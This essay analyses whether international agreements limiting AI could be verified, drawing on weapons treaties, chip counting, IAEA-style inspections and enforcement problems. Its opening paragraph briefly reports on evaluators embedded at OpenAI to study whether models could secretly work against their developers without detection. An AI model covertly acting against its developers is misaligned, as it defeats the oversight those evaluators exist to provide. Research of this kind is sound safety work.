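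OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

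When evaluators such as METR and Apollo test a company's safety claims, they are doing verification, but foreign governments have no part in it. The Chinese government did not choose these evaluators, cannot send them to inspect anything, and has little reason to accept their word about an American company.

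## Which lessons carry over to AI

Better instruments alone may not make an AI agreement verifiable. Vaynman and Volpe make the strongest case for this view. To explain why governments managed to limit some weapons technologies by agreement but not others, they compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms and warships to drones and cyber weapons.

They scored each technology high or low on distinguishability (how easily outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use it). Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert the civilian version to military use. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and they will see more unrelated secrets if it is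 highly integrated. Some scores changed over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreement is possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict the inspectors |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement is possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

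Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Space technology entered the dead zone as it matured. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts were confident that they could recognise one carrying a nuclear weapon. The United States therefore accepted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to show that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

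Vaynman and Volpe expect a problem with weapons inspections to carry over to AI. A military AI system would look like a civilian one, and any difference would be in its code. Inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings, which states would refuse because it could expose similar systems that their armed forces and companies use for many other things. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges".

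One suggestion is to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they build, though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents is a modest step of this kind. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts expect the two governments to notify each other of accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into websites, but not to negotiate comprehensive controls.

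### What the 24 technologies leave out

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion about it is an extrapolation, mainly from the five cases in the dead zone. They excluded anything that serves only as a part of a weapon or makes other weapons work better, such as microprocessors. The exclusion was reasonable because states have had little to gain from limiting such technologies, and including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

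A technology can become easier or harder to monitor over time. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart, because space rockets had grown larger and the missiles had been moved into silos. AI could become easier to monitor if developers trained the most powerful models only at a few very large sites, or harder if they learned to spread training across many sites.

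The conclusion also concerns military uses of AI, which are among the hardest things to check. Nuclear technology does better in the study partly because inspectors can check the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, the easiest step to measure, instead of searching for bombs. Negotiators could take a similar approach to AI by limiting large training runs.

### Counting chips instead of judging software

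In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the most advanced AI depends on equipment even scarcer than nuclear equipment. Countries that supply nuclear technology keep a shared list of dual-use goods, and each item on it has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Regulators could therefore concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest AI companies. If past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

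A government would have great difficulty hiding a large AI data center, which is a good answer to the claim that AI is too intangible to inspect. But inspectors who find the data center still have to work out what it is being used for. Uranium enriched to 90 percent is suspicious wherever it turns up, whereas chips used to train a banned model can be answering customers' questions later the same day.

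Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could train across many sites. Even if training the best model of 2030 requires a site visible from space, a government might by then be able to train today's best model in a warehouse if algorithms improve at the threefold yearly rate assumed earlier. Smuggling and rented computing have already made chips harder to trace than one would expect from the small number of manufacturers.

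In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. No comparable measurement can show beforehand whether an AI system will do harm. This is a serious problem for rules about how a model may behave, but less so for a limit on training, because chips and electricity are physical.

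Chips therefore offer a way out of the dead zone for limits on very large training runs. Such limits would face much the same difficulties as nuclear safeguards, provided that inspectors could check the chips without learning what else the data centre does. Counting chips would do almost nothing to help verify rules on how armies use finished models.

### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 several academics, companies and political leaders, including the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield's version would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. A separate agreement would restrict advanced chips to countries that met the standards.

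Critics replied that governments did not agree on the danger, that AI is software, and that the IAEA itself had failed. Belfield expects tests of new models to provide evidence about the danger, and considers the IAEA a success. The agency's record in the cases described here is mixed. It detected North Korea's false declaration within months, but it had visited Iraq's main nuclear site for years without discovering the enrichment research there.

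In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that countries should have the same kind of assurance about AI that the IAEA gives those without nuclear programmes, which could not obtain it for themselves. Britain and the United States test advanced models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers, but the UN has no technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. However, the IAEA gets into nuclear plants because governments have signed agreements to admit it, whereas AI companies that volunteer for tests can withdraw.

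The bigger problem is that the NPT makes IAEA safeguards compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. In AI, the United States and China are the equivalent of the nuclear powers, and their training runs matter most. Withholding chips would put pressure on a country that has to import them, but not on the United States, whose companies design most of them. An IAEA for AI might stop other countries from catching up unsafely, but the INF Treaty is a closer precedent for restraining the two leaders.

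### What the comparative studies measured

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear treaties came closest to measuring success. Baker used treaty texts, a textbook on verification, and reports from the IAEA and NTI to look for serious violations that each system had missed. There were no known major failures in the American-Russian inspections, in IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, or in the network of about 300 sensor stations that detects nuclear tests. Weaker earlier systems did fail, especially the safeguards that concentrated on declared sites.

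Baker considered only rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built into the chips. For each likely obstacle, such as secrecy or cost, Baker looked for a nuclear system that had faced something as difficult and still worked. Baker found one in every case, but the comparisons hold only if engineers first develop secure ways of checking chips and governments set up a limited system that they can expand quickly.

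This method addresses the obstacles one at a time, but an AI agreement would face them all at once. Good detection also did not keep the treaties in force. All the American-Russian inspection systems that Baker counts as successes have since ended.

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. They described each one's purpose, powers and governance, and a case of suspected cheating. They conclude that verification is essential, partly because the biological treaty had none and the Soviet programme went undetected. Five cases cannot show this on their own. A ban on biological weapons is easy to cheat on for some of the same reasons it is hard to verify, so inspectors might have missed much of the programme too.

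Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on an IAEA for AI. Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and considered how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how long it would take. Three examples received different ratings:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
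| A database of news, research papers and other public information, updated twice a day | A public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's obligations | Extra reports by developers, for example on misuse or outside audits | Medium: companies would have to be willing |
| An itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low: it needs an international body that can demand the list |

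These are one researcher's judgements of how easy the tools would be to introduce, and they give little indication of how much the tools would reveal. Nuclear accounting depends on the tool that is hardest of the three to introduce. Public information helped the IAEA identify a new enrichment building at Yongbyon, but it did not help the agency count the centrifuges inside.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written for Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected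 each other. All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment were in two-state treaties.

The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and its percentages are based on small numbers. They would fit 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-state treaties and 18 of 38 in the others, for a total of 99. If those counts are right, the tenfold difference in the use of institutions depends on the three mechanisms in two-state treaties. Counting how often treaties use a method also doesn't show whether the method works. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, but they assume the treaty would have many members. Based on their figures, a treaty between only the United States and China would probably have the two countries inspect each other.

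### Completeness is harder than correctness

The limits of inspecting only declared sites carry over to AI. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, as they could weigh Libya's declared mustard agent, but the count will not reveal an undeclared data centre.

Factory records would let inspectors compare the number of chips sold with the number declared. Inspectors would still face the same problem as accountants at a plutonium plant, because a small share of missing chips might be the result of breakage or miscounting but could also be enough for a banned training run.

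Inspectors cannot draw up a material balance for finished models, because copying a model's weights uses up nothing that they could find missing. In this respect, a model is more like a bacterial culture than a stock of uranium.

### Inspectors need an early baseline

Inspectors could reconstruct South Africa's uranium production because the plant's logs had survived. In Iraq and North Korea, they lost evidence they could not replace. AI inspectors would also need early records, since every chip sold without a record is harder to find later. As a first step towards a chip agreement, Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and entering it in a registry, much as New START did with missiles.

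The lesson about starting early applies only partly to chips, because a late start does less lasting damage. Plutonium from 1990 can still be used in a bomb, but chips wear out, and new ones outperform them within a few years. Better algorithms offset some of this by keeping old chips useful for longer.

The lesson about keeping records applies fully to AI models. If a limit covers all the computing used to develop a model, inspectors need to know how the developer trained earlier versions, and they cannot determine this from the finished weights. Companies could preserve the logs of large training runs now, before governments agree on any limit.

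### Inspections that require an accusation go unused

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet Wasil and colleagues count the power to hold them as one reason the OPCW is effective. At most, the threat of an inspection may have deterred a state from cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that such inspections go unused when the suspect has a powerful ally, but this explains only some cases. Governments also hold back because they might be wrong, expose a spy or provoke a counter-accusation.

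All these reasons would apply to AI, so the lesson carries over. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. Governments would then not have to accuse anyone, but the system could produce many false alarms. If instruments monitored 1,000 data centres and each centre triggered a false alarm once every five years, inspectors would have to visit 200 innocent sites a year. That is close to the number of industry inspections the OPCW made each year before the pandemic.

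The INF Treaty took a simpler approach. It gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits to declared sites, so neither had to explain why it wanted a visit. The United States and China could do the same with data centres. A quota would not help with undeclared sites, where whoever requested an inspection would still have to explain their suspicions.

### Host secrets need technical protection

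This lesson holds even more strongly for AI, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas an inspector who glimpses a warhead learns at most something about its design.

Baker argues that states have already accepted foreign inspectors close to their secrets. They did so under tight restrictions. The Americans at Votkinsk stayed outside the plant, and New START let the host cover its warheads. The nuclear powers have built and demonstrated information barriers, but no treaty has relied on one to confirm a warhead. AI negotiators would need equivalent protection from the start. The weapons cases show why it is worth developing but offer little experience of using it under a treaty.

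### Hosts suspect inspectors of spying

Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so disclosing the location of a data centre should be acceptable. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway. But inspectors would also learn about power supplies, cooling and security, which would be useful to a saboteur.

That risk depends on what else the two governments are planning. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage the AI projects of any rival that tried to dominate the others. A government that expected such attacks would have the same reason as Iran to fear that its rivals would use inspectors' reports to choose targets. States would find it difficult to threaten a rival with sabotage while asking it to accept inspections.

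UNMOVIC reduced suspicion in Iraq by employing its own staff and giving governments no intelligence in return for theirs. An inspectorate for AI could copy those rules. It would also have to convince the host that its instruments contained nothing hidden, as the Americans had to do with their X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

### Findings do not enforce themselves

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) uses Iran and Syria to show that inspection agencies depend on the Security Council and the major powers for enforcement. The lesson applies even more strongly to AI, because the United States and China can each veto any Security Council penalty against themselves. Each would probably have to punish the other's violations by resuming its own training, which would do little if the violator were already far ahead.

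Governments would also have less time to respond to violations. The IAEA's Board took more than four months to refer Iran to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant in September 2005, and almost fifteen months after its June 2025 finding. An AI developer could complete one 100-day training run in the first period and four in the second.

Wasil thinks that even an agreement that broke down could be worthwhile, if researchers used the time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. The North Korean freeze lasted only eight years, but it kept North Korea from producing a great deal of plutonium. North Korea then restarted the same small reactor it had shut down, whereas an AI developer might restart with better chips and algorithms, so a pause would need to produce real progress on safety.

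### Staff, speed and private ownership

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to compete, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than the billions Belfield expected a single training run to cost. It would be harder to persuade member states to pay inspectors several times as much as their own diplomats.

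The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which forces out experienced people. If an AI agency had the same rule, its inspectors would keep going back to work for the companies they had inspected. The nature of the work is a difficulty as well as the pay. Wasil and colleagues quote a 1946 American report on controlling atomic energy, which warned that a job consisting only of policing "lacks any dynamic qualities". They suggest giving the agency research to do as well.

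Technical limits that stay fixed for decades do not carry over to AI. The chemical treaty's inspection rules have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a computing limit should rise or fall over time. Belfield says the threshold of 10²⁶ operations should rise so that it keeps covering only the few largest models. But if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. Either way, members would need to be able to change it quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has used this to block updates to the arrangement's control lists.

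Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies are leading AI development. A treaty binds states, so each government would first need laws that compel its companies to cooperate. Even the modest US-China incident channel has this problem. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

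Private ownership also has advantages for inspectors. Chemical companies helped design inspections of their own plants, and they lobbied for the treaty because staying outside it would have reduced their exports. AI companies might do the same if their access to chips or foreign customers depended on joining a treaty. Coe and Vaynman's theory also predicts that inspections are less dangerous for a government when private firms own the sites and the armed forces work elsewhere. That advantage shrinks as the armed forces buy their AI from the same companies.
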